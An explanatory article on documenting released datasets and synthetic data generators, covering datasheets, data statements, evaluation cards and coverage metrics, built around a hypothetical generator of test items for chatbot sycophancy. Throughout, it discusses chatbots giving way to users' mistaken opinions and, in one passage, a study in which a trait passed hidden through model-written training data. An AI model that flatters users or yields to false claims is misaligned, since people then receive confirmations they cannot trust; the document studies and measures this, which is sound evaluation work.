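# Documentation for Released Datasets and Data Generators: What It Should Cover, What It Leaves Out and Whether It Changes Use

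## Datasets, generators and the documents that come with them

Dataset documentation describes what a dataset contains, how its makers put it together and what they think it is good for. It matters most in machine learning, where teams often train or test their systems on data from other teams they may never speak to. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several standard forms, such as the datasheet, a set of answers to a standard list of questions. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face also give each dataset a descriptive page, called a dataset card. Language models now write thousands of training examples and test questions, and teams sometimes release the program that writes them.

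### Fixed collections and programs that write more

A dataset is a collection of items in a common form, such as photographs with labels or questions with answers. Developers use some datasets to train a model, which means adjusting it based on the items, and others to test a finished model by giving it the items and scoring its replies. A test set that many people use to compare systems is usually called a benchmark, though the vocabulary is unsettled. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, defines an "evaluation" as a set of tasks presented to a model. It notes in a footnote that other people call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

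A generator is a program that produces items and that other people can run to make more. Its output is called synthetic data, as opposed to data collected from people or the world. Today a generator usually consists of a language model, a set of prompts (written instructions to the model) and filters that remove bad output. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, explain one such system, Simula, using a dataset of stories about cats. The model first lists ways the stories can vary, such as type of cat, format and audience. It expands each of these into a tree of narrower categories, from "domestic" down to "British shorthair". The program then draws a combination from the trees (house cat, poem, travel enthusiast), and the model turns it into a specific instruction, such as a request for a haiku about a house cat's adventure,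 and writes the haiku. Finally, the model checks whether the animal is a house cat, whether the text is a haiku and whether an adventure takes place, and the program rejects or repairs whatever fails.

Anthropic's researchers released Bloom, a generator of behavioural tests for models, in December 2025 (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A researcher describes the behaviour to test for in a configuration file, called the seed. Bloom then generates scenarios, simulates the user in a conversation with the model under test, and scores the transcript. A second run from the same seed gives different transcripts, unless the researcher sets up a static mode with identical prompts. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask people to cite any Bloom score together with its seed, and the page for another implementation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, gives the same advice. Someone documenting a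 generator has to describe a process when nobody has yet seen most of its output, whereas someone documenting a fixed dataset could in principle have read every item.

*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction for test scores, between a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark and its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions, so two models that differ significantly on the benchmark may not differ significantly across the wider universe. A user who runs a data generator again samples only what that generator can produce, not the wider universe, because its prompts never call for some items and its filters remove others.

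### Writers, readers and the choices readers face

Datasets and generators are both artifacts, meaning research products that others reuse, and the people who make an artifact usually write its documentation too. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) intended the documentation for both the creators, who think harder about their choices when they have to write them down, and the "consumers", who need enough information to decide whether to use the data. They thought policy makers, consumer advocates and the people whose data the set contains might read it too.

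Creators tend to picture a narrower readership than they get. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, worked for two years with teams at Google on a documentation format of their own. Creators there imagined a single kind of reader, one with deep technical knowledge who already knew similar datasets. Few actual readers fitted that picture. Some were reviewers who would never touch the data and whose job was to decide whether others should. The reader who matters most in what follows is the downstream user, someone who did not make the artifact and uses it to train, test or choose a system. (Pushkarna and colleagues reserve "user" for a person further along still, the one who uses a product that rests on the data.)

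Downstream users have to decide whether to use a released dataset or generator, and for what. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists what to establish before adopting someone else's test: what its makers claim it measures, whether the items cover the relevant tasks, whether their format resembles real use, whether their difficulty suits the comparison, how varied they are, and whether the models under test may already have trained on them. Much of this is hard to establish without help from the test's makers.

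Users need to know what is wrong with a dataset before they can correct for it. A user who finds a dataset too narrow can add to it. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) starts from persona descriptions and multiple-choice questions that Anthropic released, then uses a language model to write three more sets, on culture, policy outside the United States and office life, to test whether its method still works there. Other users might weight some items more heavily, or keep the data as it is and make a smaller claim from it.

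### Coverage, diversity, style and intended use

Coverage is how much of the range of cases that the creators set out to represent appears in the artifact. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a program whose tree of cat types lacks a branch for big wild cats will never include a lion, even if it writes a million stories. Coverage always depends on the stated range, so a collection of stories about house cats can cover its range without lions.

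Diversity is how much the items differ from one another, regardless of the range the creators meant to cover. A dataset can cover more of that range while its items differ less. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares language models' and humans' answers to a survey about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model answer touched four themes and the typical human answer one, yet the model answers were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535 against 0.347 for the humans.

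The reverse case, a varied dataset that leaves out a group, causes more trouble because the omission is harder to see than the variety. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined 135 datasets whose makers presented them as diverse, and found that "diverse" could refer to anything from weather to writing style. One of them, the Broad Twitter Corpus, gathers English posts from the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland, Canada and Australia. These posts can differ a great deal from one another, but someone who needs to know how a system handles English from Singapore or Botswana will find no posts from either country.

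Summary statistics can hide the same kind of gap in synthetic data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a generator can reproduce a population's overall averages and still distort its small subgroups. Davidson and colleagues compared the diversity and coverage of collected datasets with those of Simula's output. The collected datasets were sometimes more diverse and sometimes less, but nearly always covered less of the subject. The comparison somewhat favors Simula, because Simula also generated the trees used as the standard.

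Style means the patterns of wording, length, format and tone that items share apart from their content, and it can change a result by itself. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model backs down when its answer is challenged. Some of the scripted objections name a rival answer and others only express doubt. Adding a named answer, with the timing of the objection unchanged, raised the share of replies that followed the user by between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points. When they moved an instruction about answer format from the objection into the question, one small model backed down 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. With so few questions neither figure is firm, but the difference between the two models is statistically significant. In synthetic data, much of the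 style comes from the model that writes the text. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of model strongly affected the form of the text, and that the models were often wordier than the human participants.

Intended use covers the purposes the creators say the artifact is suitable for. Bloom's creators recommend it for judging behaviour such as bias or deception. They advise against using it to test whether a mathematical solution is right or code runs, because the model that does the scoring may not be able to tell. These uses are out of scope, which a user could hardly guess from Bloom's transcripts alone.

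### A generator of mistaken opinions

A hypothetical release consists of a generator and 1,000 items from one run. The generator writes questions to test whether a chatbot gives way to a user's mistaken opinion. In a typical item, the user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, adds that they taught this to schoolchildren for years, and asks the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot passes if it corrects the user and fails if it agrees. One language model writes the items using the creators' list of topics and several kinds of pressure, and another discards any item in which the user's opinion is not clearly wrong.

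Researchers call this failing sycophancy, and developers have reason to test for it. After OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, the company wrote that its pre-launch tests had generally looked good, but that none of its deployment evaluations had tracked sycophancy. Several test sets now exist, and they differ widely. One, reused in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), covers three topics (philosophy, politics and natural language processing) in a single format, in which the user gives some personal background and asks the model to pick one of two stances. The benchmark in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) has 4,950 prompts in 33 topic categories, in which the user states a view and seeks agreement, for example with "Don't you agree?".

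That benchmark scores every agreement as a failure, although many opinions are correct or matters of taste. This raises a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore label the claims in their dataset, SycoDrift, by how sound they are, and count agreement as sycophantic only where the claim needed correcting. SycoDrift is probably the real dataset most similar to the hypothetical generator's sample. It has 3,298 machine-written messages, spread over 210 combinations of subject, pressure tactic, stakes and the user's openness to disagreement. The hypothetical creators handle the same problem with their filter, which works only if the filtering model can recognise a mistaken opinion.

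Suppose a downstream user runs a chatbot for a chain of pharmacies and wants to know whether it holds to the correct answer when a customer is wrong about a dose. She reads the 1,000 items. They are varied, covering astronomy, football, cookery and medieval kings, but none concerns medicines. The items don't show her why, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the topic list omits medicine, she can add it and run the generator again. If the filtering model threw out the medical items because it could not tell whether the customer was wrong, a longer topic list won't help and she has to change the filter. The gap could also be due to chance, since a generator that writes about medicines once in every thousand items on average will leave them out of a 1,000-item sample more than a third of the time.

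### What the items alone leave hidden

Filters are the hardest part to reconstruct, because the released set doesn't contain the rejected items. Simula's checks rejected 2% of a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and 61% of a set of law examination questions, a subject on which the model that wrote the questions scored only 57%. In a separate trial on mathematics problems, a disproportionate share of the rejected answers belonged to problems that the model rated as harder. This kind of filter can make a set both more accurate and easier. In the running example, it might remove the subtle mistakes, on which a chatbot is perhaps most likely to give way, and leave a thousand obvious ones that any chatbot would correct.

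The items also don't show why they were created. The message about the Great Wall reads the same whether its creators wanted to rank chatbots, to train one to hold its ground, or to find the messages most likely to make one give way. In the last case, the failure rate on their items will overstate how often a chatbot gives way in ordinary conversation. A user also can't tell from the items what the creators asked the writing model for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 210 of SycoDrift's messages with the pressure tactics requested, using two automated judges that had played no part in writing them. Both judges found the intended tactic in 75.7% of the messages, but they agreed that it was the dominant one in only 23.3%. The tactic labels therefore record what the creators requested and are not a reliable guide to what the model wrote.

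It also matters which model writes the data. When Bloom's creators had different models invent political test questions, GPT-5 produced largely neutral ones and Grok 4 produced more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. A reader might notice that slant, but other traits may be impossible to notice. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase unrelated text, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Researchers dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. If that is right, the risk depends on how the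 downstream user trains, which a dataset's creators cannot know in advance. They can at least name the model that wrote the data, which takes one line.

Users may need a dataset's makers to interpret even what is plainly visible in the data. Pushkarna and colleagues describe a Google dataset with labels for the apparent age of people in photographs, nearly 40% of which were "unknown". Internal reviewers could not tell whether that share was acceptable until they talked to the team. It turned out that high numbers of unknowns are fairly normal in datasets of that kind.

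People disagree about what a document should supply to fill such gaps. Some think it should record the creators' considered answers, others that it should report measurements, others that it should let outsiders check its claims, and others that it should satisfy a rule or standard. They are divided over what published documents leave out and whether documents change what users do with the artifact.

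## Written answers by the creators: datasheets and data statements

One view is that documentation is a form of testimony. The creators of a dataset know things about it that nobody could recover from the data, so they should write them down. For example, the makers of the generator of mistaken opinions know why they picked astronomy and football, which kinds of pressure they tried and dropped, and whether anyone checked the filtering model's verdicts. Nobody could learn this by measuring the 1,000 items. Pushkarna and colleagues found that creators struggled most with questions like these, because they had to put into words what they knew only implicitly.

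Answering the questions may also make creators rethink their dataset. Gebru and colleagues ask them to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. A team that has to name the larger set its data will represent may notice that it never decided on one. Some facts are also harder to get later, so a workshop participant quoted in *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) advises drafting the document while making the data.

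The argument for this second benefit is stronger than the evidence. Teams at Google that filled in cards with Pushkarna and colleagues did find things to improve, such as the need to agree early on what the terms in their labels meant. But Pushkarna and colleagues had designed the format themselves, and they didn't compare these teams with teams that wrote nothing. Karen Boyd's experiment with datasheets tested engineers who read them, not creators who wrote them.

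### The datasheet's seven groups of questions

The name "datasheet" comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish one for every component, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues give the example of capacitors, which all share one idealised mathematical model. Real capacitors depart from that model in different ways, and which departure matters depends on the circuit. Similarly, a topic missing from a dataset can be harmless to one user and a serious problem for another, so the maker has to describe the gap and let users judge whether it matters.

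The analogy with electronics datasheets is weaker on testing. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets standards for how manufacturers make and test components, so readers can compare a figure in one maker's datasheet with the same figure in another's. Gebru and colleagues offered questions but no tests, so their readers get each creator's own untested answers on the same list of subjects.

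Gebru and her colleagues revised the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" for about two years, first by answering them for two well-known datasets and then by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions that could be answered with just yes or no. They also moved questions about law and ethics out of a separate section and into the relevant stages of the work, where teams were more likely to answer them. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

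The published version has fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow a dataset's life.

*Motivation* covers why the creators made the dataset, who they are and who funded it. The purpose matters most for reuse because it affects how to interpret a failure rate on the items.

*Composition* is the longest group of questions. It covers what each item is, how many there are, what labels they carry, and what errors, duplicates or sensitive material they contain. To document coverage, the creators should say whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set. If it is, they should name the larger set and explain either how they checked that the sample represents it or why it does not.

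*Collection* covers how the creators obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, over what period, and whether the people described in the data knew and agreed. Downstream users will mostly want to know, for each value, whether the creators observed it, people reported it about themselves, or a program guessed it, and whether anyone checked it.

*Preprocessing* covers cleaning, labelling and the removal of items, and whether the creators kept the raw data. If they did not, a user who distrusts a filter cannot see what it removed.

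The *Uses* questions cover past uses, other possible uses, uses to avoid, and anything about the data's make-up or history that could affect future uses. Gebru and colleagues added this group after their trials with product teams.

*Distribution* covers licences and legal restrictions. *Maintenance* covers who looks after the dataset, where they list errors, whether old versions will stay available and how users will hear of changes. Users need the maintenance answers when they compare a new score on the dataset with last year's, because the creators may have deleted bad items in between.

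Gebru and colleagues wrote in a 2020 draft that a datasheet does not verify or prove a dataset's composition, and that it does not demonstrate construct validity, although it may contain enough to show that construct validity is lacking. In the running example, the creators might write that their filter removes every opinion that is not clearly wrong. This describes what they wanted the filter to do, but it is not evidence that the filter works. If they add that the same model wrote and judged the items, the reader has a reason to doubt that the filter works.

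They also wrote that nobody should automate the writing, since the point is to make creators reflect. McMillan-Major and colleagues agree, arguing that automation distances authors from the dataset. Pushkarna and colleagues are more open to automating counts and statistical summaries, where they think a program can be more accurate than a person. These positions are easy to reconcile, because creators need to reflect to explain their choices but not to count items. A language model that drafts the document from the data alone can supply the counts but has no access to the creators' reasons.

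### The data statement and whose language it describes

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) addresses a narrower problem, which is that a system trained on language from particular people tends to work less well for others. Researchers in medicine and psychology describe who took part in a study, so that a doctor, for example, can judge whether the result applies to a given patient. A data statement similarly describes the people whose language is in a dataset.

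The original version of the data statement has nine elements. Bender and Friedman illustrate them with a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets that researchers compiled to study hate speech detection.

The *curation rationale* records which texts the creators chose and why. The researchers searched Twitter for contentious terms, some suggested by members of feminist Facebook groups, and added the timelines of some people who used the terms often. *Language variety* combines a standard code with a prose description, which can be as specific as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". The researchers knew only that the tweets included both Australian and American English.

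*Speaker demographic* covers age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social and economic status, the number of speakers and any disordered speech. The tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts, and nobody had asked the owners for these details, so the statement gives estimates and labels them as such. *Annotator demographic* does the same for the people who assigned the labels. Sixteen were experts with informal training in gender studies and critical race theory. Thirteen of them were women, and twelve had Danish as their only native language. Another 1,065 were paid online workers, about whom the researchers knew little beyond country of residence.

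*Speech situation* covers time, place, audience, whether people spoke or wrote, and whether they did so spontaneously or with editing. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. *Text characteristics* covers genre and topic, and the racist tweets mostly concerned Islam. The last three elements are *recording quality*, *other* matters, and a *provenance appendix* containing the data statements of any datasets used to build the documented one.

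Someone who wants to moderate a football forum can learn from this that a classifier built from the tweets labelled "hate speech" was trained only on the kinds that appear in English tweets about Islam and a cookery contest.

Bender and Friedman proposed writing each data statement in two lengths. The long form goes into the paper that introduces the dataset and into the documentation of systems that use it. The short form, 60 to 100 words with a pointer to the long one, goes into every later paper that uses the data for training or testing. From their own two examples, they estimated that writing a statement takes two to three hours at most once the information is available, though gathering that information can take far longer.

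### How a data statement might prevent a wrong generalisation

Bender and Friedman most wanted to prevent what they call emergent bias, which arises when people apply a system built for one context in another. In their invented example, a university hospital in the American Midwest builds a program that successfully detects signs of infectious disease in local tweets. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, then uses the program on tweets from Abuja, but its doctors start ordering unnecessary tests and the program misses local trends. This happens because a small third-party component discards tweets that it classifies as "not English". Its makers had trained it on edited British and American text, so it discards most of the relevant tweets from Abuja before the rest of the program can process them.

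With a data statement for that component, the staff in Abuja could have compared "highly edited US and UK English" with the tweets in front of them and asked for a replacement. The statement only supplies the missing fact about the data to a reader who already knows the local situation. This works only if the component has a statement, someone looks it up for a minor third-party part, and that person sees why it matters. Bender and Friedman accept that data statements alone do not solve the problem of bias, but call them "a critical enabling infrastructure".

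Bender and Friedman also imagined a failure in which a professional association makes data statements compulsory in 2028, with strict fields. Fewer papers come from under-represented regions because reviewers reject their incomplete statements, and other researchers stop making new datasets because they can reuse an old one and copy its statement. Bender and Friedman therefore wanted the practice to spread widely before anyone standardised it.

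### What changed in later versions

In May 2020 McMillan-Major and colleagues ran a three-day online workshop in which 38 practitioners from 16 countries wrote data statements for 29 datasets. Participants worked in pairs or small groups, with one person interviewing another about the data. This worked well because the interviewers did not know what the creators took for granted, so their questions brought out a useful level of detail.

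The workshop also exposed gaps in the form. Participants put general introductions in the curation rationale because it came first. They used "recording quality", which was meant for microphones and cameras, to report errors from scanned text and unreliable data feeds. The second version has fifteen elements, including a summary, preprocessing, limitations and a glossary, and renames "recording quality" to "capture quality". The third version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, adds distribution and maintenance for a total of seventeen. This version covers much the same topics as the datasheet, with more on language.

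Two pieces of its advice matter for reuse. Creators should note difficulties as they occur, and what they did about them, so that the limitations section does not depend on memory. They should also say when they don't know something. In the tweet example, a reader who sees that the researchers had no ages for the online workers won't assume that someone checked them.

Two other formats were designed for readers with less time. The Dataset Nutrition Label, modelled on food labels, summarises a dataset's make-up in a short standard layout for experts and non-experts. Its makers later added intended uses and some of the datasheet's questions. Data Cards, Google's format, has 31 themes and places questions at three levels of detail side by side, so a hurried reader can stop after the first. On sensitive attributes, for instance, the first question is whether the dataset contains any, the second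 is whether the creators collected them on purpose, and the third is why they are there and how that might affect use.

In their work on Data Cards, Pushkarna and colleagues also saw creators copy a finished card for a similar dataset and edit it, which spread errors from card to card. Others wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. The copying weakens the case for written answers, because it involves none of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted, and the finished card can look just as complete.

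### When nobody collected the data

These forms do not suit generators well. Many of the datasheet's collection questions concern people: how much the creators paid them, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw. Gebru and colleagues tell creators to skip questions that do not apply, so the makers of a generator could reasonably skip most of this group, but they would then leave out the stage at which they made most of their choices.

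Some of the datasheet questions also work for a generator. Gebru and colleagues ask about the "mechanisms or procedures" of collection and list software programs among their examples. For a generator, the answer is the writing model, its instructions and the filter. They also ask for the sampling strategy, which here is how the program picks a topic and a kind of pressure for each item. Their question about whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set needs two answers. The 1,000 items are a sample of what the generator can produce, and that output is in turn a selection from the mistakes people actually bring to chatbots. Creators can easily give the first answer and forget the second, although the second determines whether the test results apply to real customers.

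In a data statement for a dataset that consists entirely of synthetic text, McMillan-Major and Bender ask for the demographics of the people whose language the generating model learned from, if available. Creators who use a commercial model will rarely have that information, but they can still describe the speakers they asked the model to imitate. Readers need to know, for example, if half the items were written in the voice of a retired teacher and none in the voice of a worried parent with poor English.

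A harder problem is that the creators know what they requested, but the result may differ, as the pressure tactics in SycoDrift did. The creators are good sources on their motives, topic lists and reasons for a filter, but a count is better evidence of what the items are like. The exact prompts and settings are better copied from the program than recalled.

Gebru and colleagues concede that their form suits dynamic datasets poorly, and suggest a new datasheet for each version where versions are few. But every run of a generator makes a new version. Creators can manage this by separating the answers that hold for every run (purpose, topic list, filter, uses) from those that hold for only one (number of items, duplicates, errors found). The answers for every run stay true only while the generator's settings stay the same. When the user at the pharmacy chain adds medicines to the topic list,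 she becomes a creator herself, and the original team's assurances about the filter no longer apply to her items.

### Wording a statement of intended use

The entry on intended use depends more on the creators than any other entry does, and it is easy to write badly. One reviewer at Google gave a card a middling mark for usefulness. The team had clearly collected the data to evaluate a particular model, but they never explained in the card what that model did, so the reviewer found it hard to tell which other uses would suit the data and asked for examples.

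For the generator of mistaken opinions, a vague entry might read:

> This dataset is intended for research on sycophancy in language models. Users should consider its limitations before applying it in other settings.

Nothing here is false, and the user at the pharmacy chain gets nothing from it. She can't tell whether checking a shop's chatbot counts as research, or which limitations she should consider. A more useful entry could read:

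> These items are suitable for comparing chatbots on whether they correct an adult who states a common factual mistake, in English, in a single message, and asks for agreement. They are not suitable as the only training data, because the user is wrong in every item and a model could learn to contradict everybody. The failure rate does not estimate how often a chatbot gives way in ordinary conversation, because we asked for strong pressure in every item. Neither the items nor the generator is suitable for medicine, law or personal finance. We left those topics out because our filtering model often could not tell whether a claim was wrong, and adding them to the topic list will not fix that. We have not tried other languages or longer conversations.

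This answer is several times as long as the vague one, but it is also more informative. It specifies a decision, comparing chatbots, while the vague answer gives only a field. It separates uses that the creators know to be bad from uses they have not tried, so a reader who wants to test in Spanish knows that nobody has found a problem but also that nobody has looked for one. It also gives a reason for each warning.

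The reasons matter because, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, creators cannot anticipate every use. Suppose a museum wants to test its audio guide on questions about paintings. The entry does not mention art, but it explains that the filter fails where the filtering model can't tell correct items from incorrect ones, so the museum can ask how well that model handles questions about paintings. The user at the pharmacy chain also learns that the filter is why medicines are missing, and she will need a pharmacist to check the items.

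Creators can also warn against too much. An entry that advises against every use except the one in the original paper protects the creators but helps the reader no more than a vague entry does. A fair test of a warning is whether the creators can support it with something they saw or with the way they built the data.

### Extending the approach to evaluations

A datasheet describes the items in a test but leaves out most of what happens between the items and the score, such as who or what judges the answers. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at Meta, covers these steps with 27 questions under five headings: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. Its answer options suit data generators better than the datasheet does, because they include synthetic inputs as a data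 source and "infinite" as a size, for evaluations that keep producing new data.

Bordes and colleagues also split intended use into four purposes: guiding development, choosing between models, deciding whether a system is ready for release, and advancing research. A good test for one purpose can be poor for another, because developers want speed and detailed diagnosis, while people deciding on a release need a test that exposes rare but serious failures. The generator of mistaken opinions is for choosing between models, but a pharmacy chain about to launch a chatbot needs to decide whether it is ready for release.

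The Meta team's example cards include some good warnings. For example, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI, is listed as unsuitable for judging production code because it has no tests of style, documentation or security. Other entries are wrong. The card for MT-Bench, which scores chatbots on 80 two-part questions, lists its design as a "continuous arena with periodic updates". That describes Chatbot Arena, a separate platform from the same group, which the card lists elsewhere as a similar benchmark. The Meta team was describing other people's work, so this mistake is a small reason to have creators write their own answers. It also shows that a completed form can still contain errors.

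Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, go further and ask the creators of a benchmark to state what it assumes about the setting in which people will use the model. They distinguish two kinds of assumption by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions concern the conversations, for example that patients write the way doctors do. Anyone with a sample of real conversations can test these by checking whether the benchmark's prompts and replies follow the same distribution. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that a patient follows the advice, and can't be tested with a sample of conversations.

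Their case is a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026. Given complete descriptions of a patient's condition in a single prompt, language models identified the condition 95% of the time. When members of the public consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues write the gap for a model $f$ as a sum over assumptions,

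$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a,$$

where $R_B$ is performance on the benchmark, $R_D$ performance in deployment, and $\Gamma_a$ the part due to assumption $a$. They then drop the assumptions one at a time. With queries written by patients instead of doctors, accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, so that assumption accounts for 12 percentage points. When the patients' queries run over several turns, it falls to 64%, another 19 points. These two task assumptions together make up 31 points, and Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions.

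The split is rough. Dropping the assumptions in the other order could change the 12 and the 19, though not their sum. The 30 is the remainder, so it includes the effect of any difference between benchmark and trial that nobody examined. Even so, the exercise answers the complaint that a list of assumptions only tells practitioners what they already know. They may well know that patients write differently from doctors and that real conversations have several turns, but without the numbers they could not have known which accounts for more of the gap.

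Raman and colleagues propose to record the assumptions on a BenchmarkCard, and they divide the labour. The creators fill in their half once, with facts about how they built the test. Each practitioner then fills in a further column on whether each assumption holds in the setting at hand. This spares the creators from having to foresee every use. Here is how the card might look for the pharmacy chain, with the questions lightly adapted:

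| Question | Kind | The creators' answer | Does it hold at the pharmacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the messages? | Task | A language model, from our topics and kinds of pressure | No. Customers write their own. |
| Does each message contain all the information needed? | Task | Yes | Partly. A customer may not mention her other medicines. |
| One message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No. Customers can keep insisting. |
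| Does the test treat the chatbot's reply as the end of the matter? | Outcome | Yes | No. The customer decides what to take. |
| What does the score count? | Outcome | Replies that correct the user | No. The chain cares about the dose taken. |

The cards are a proposal that Raman and colleagues say they have not yet validated. Although the column is mostly "no", the user at the pharmacy chain need not give up on the generator. She can check the first three rows against a sample of the chain's own chat transcripts and adjust the items. For the last two rows, she has to find out what customers did after reading the reply.

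## Measured coverage, style and diversity

The user at the pharmacy chain can fill in much of her column only by counting something in her own transcripts. Another group of researchers thinks a dataset's creators should do more of the counting before release and publish the results. They object that a written answer such as "the items cover a wide range of everyday topics" is hard to prove wrong, because it could describe a set with six topics or one with six hundred. If the creators publish a figure and define what it measures, other people can check whether it is correct.

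### From open questions to scores

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that datasheets consist of open questions with no criteria for a good answer, so readers have to judge the quality of the data themselves. They think conference checklists are little better, because "yes", "no" and "N/A" can't describe, for example, a dataset that people labelled with a language model's help.

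The proposed alternative, DataRubrics, has ten headings: data sources, annotators, novelty, the creation process, the task the data serves, annotation guidelines, quality assurance, human languages, other notations such as those for molecules, and code. Under each heading, a reviewer chooses labels from a fixed list, gives a reason and points to the supporting passage. The form is machine-readable, so a language model can also do the review.

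Winata and colleagues had specialists apply the rubric to 100 papers submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and had a second specialist check each one. When the team rechecked 100 of the results with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong, often because a specialist had recorded human labelling as machine labelling. They see this as a reason to let models assist reviewers. The 26% is a rough figure, because people working from a model's output tend to find the errors it flagged and miss the ones it also made.

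DataRubrics makes documents easier to compare, but reviewers apply it to a dataset's paper without opening the dataset. They can record that experts checked the items, but not how many items are wrong.

Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, propose to score the data itself. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, where companies may submit medical AI that they trained or tested on synthetic data. Their examples include synthetic mammograms that did well on standard measures of resemblance although they showed several nipples on one breast, and a machine-written summary of a patient's record that mentioned a swollen leg when the record did not. They suggest seven criteria, which carry over to text fairly easily. (Their list opens with "correctness", but the criterion they go on to define is "congruence".)

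| Criterion | For synthetic medical data | For the generator of mistaken opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely does its distribution match that of patient data? | Do the items resemble messages people really send? |
| Coverage | Does it span the variety of patient data, including new but plausible cases? | Which topics and kinds of pressure appear, and how often? |
| Constraint | Does it respect known limits, such as anatomy? | Is the user's opinion wrong in every item? |
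| Completeness | Are all the necessary details there? | Does every item come with its topic, pressure and correct answer? |
| Compliance | Does it meet privacy rules and format standards? | Does any item repeat a real person's message? |
| Comprehension | Can users understand how the creators made it? | Can users understand how the generator works? |
| Consistency | Does quality hold across patient groups and over time? | Are the astronomy items as sound as the cookery items, and the next run as sound as this one? |

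The scores go on a card, alongside the intended use, the limitations, the results of any trial on a real task and experts' findings from reviewing samples. Zamzmi and colleagues also wrote a program library that computes many of the scores. Some scores are more objective than others. A program can count missing labels, but the suggested measure of comprehension is a subjective rating of how clear the documentation is.

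### Coverage of a stated list

Suppose the creators of the generator list ten topics and four kinds of pressure: a claim of expertise, an emotional stake, an appeal to common knowledge and a plain request for agreement. Pairing each topic with each kind of pressure gives 40 cells, which would hold 25 items each if the 1,000 items were spread evenly. The creators count a cell as filled if it holds at least 10 items. If 31 cells do, coverage is 31/40, or 77.5%.

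They need a minimum because a user can learn almost nothing from a cell with one item. Even with ten items, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points if the chatbot gives way half the time. The choice of minimum also changes the reported coverage. With a minimum of five, perhaps 36 cells would count, and the creators could report 90% for the same items.

The choice of topics affects coverage even more. None of the ten topics is medicine, so the creators could fill all 40 cells, report 100%, and still have no items on medicine for the user at the pharmacy chain. If she adds medicine as an eleventh topic, she adds four empty cells, and coverage by the same 1,000 items drops to 31/44, or 70.5%. Someone also has to assign each item to a cell. In SycoDrift, the main pressure in the finished message was often not the one the creators had requested, so counting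 by request probably overstates coverage.

Creators who count items by cell can see what to fix. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had language models write whole test suites under quotas for subject, format and difficulty. After each batch, their program compared the counts with the quotas and requested more items where there were too few. They then measured how far the finished suite departed from the plan. Requesting more items helps little, though, if the filter is causing the shortfall.

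### Coverage of real messages

A list includes only the cases its makers thought of. Creators can instead compare their items with a reference set, which is a sample of real examples. Here that might be 200 messages in which people state mistaken opinions to a chatbot.

The usual measure comes from Naeem and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. An embedding model first turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages it treats as similar lie close together. Each reference message then gets a neighbourhood, whose radius is the distance to its $k$-th nearest fellow reference message. The message counts as covered if at least one generated item falls inside. With $N$ reference messages $X_i$, generated items $Y_j$, a distance $d$ and radius $r_k(X_i)$,

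$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_j d(X_i, Y_j) \le r_k(X_i)\right].$$

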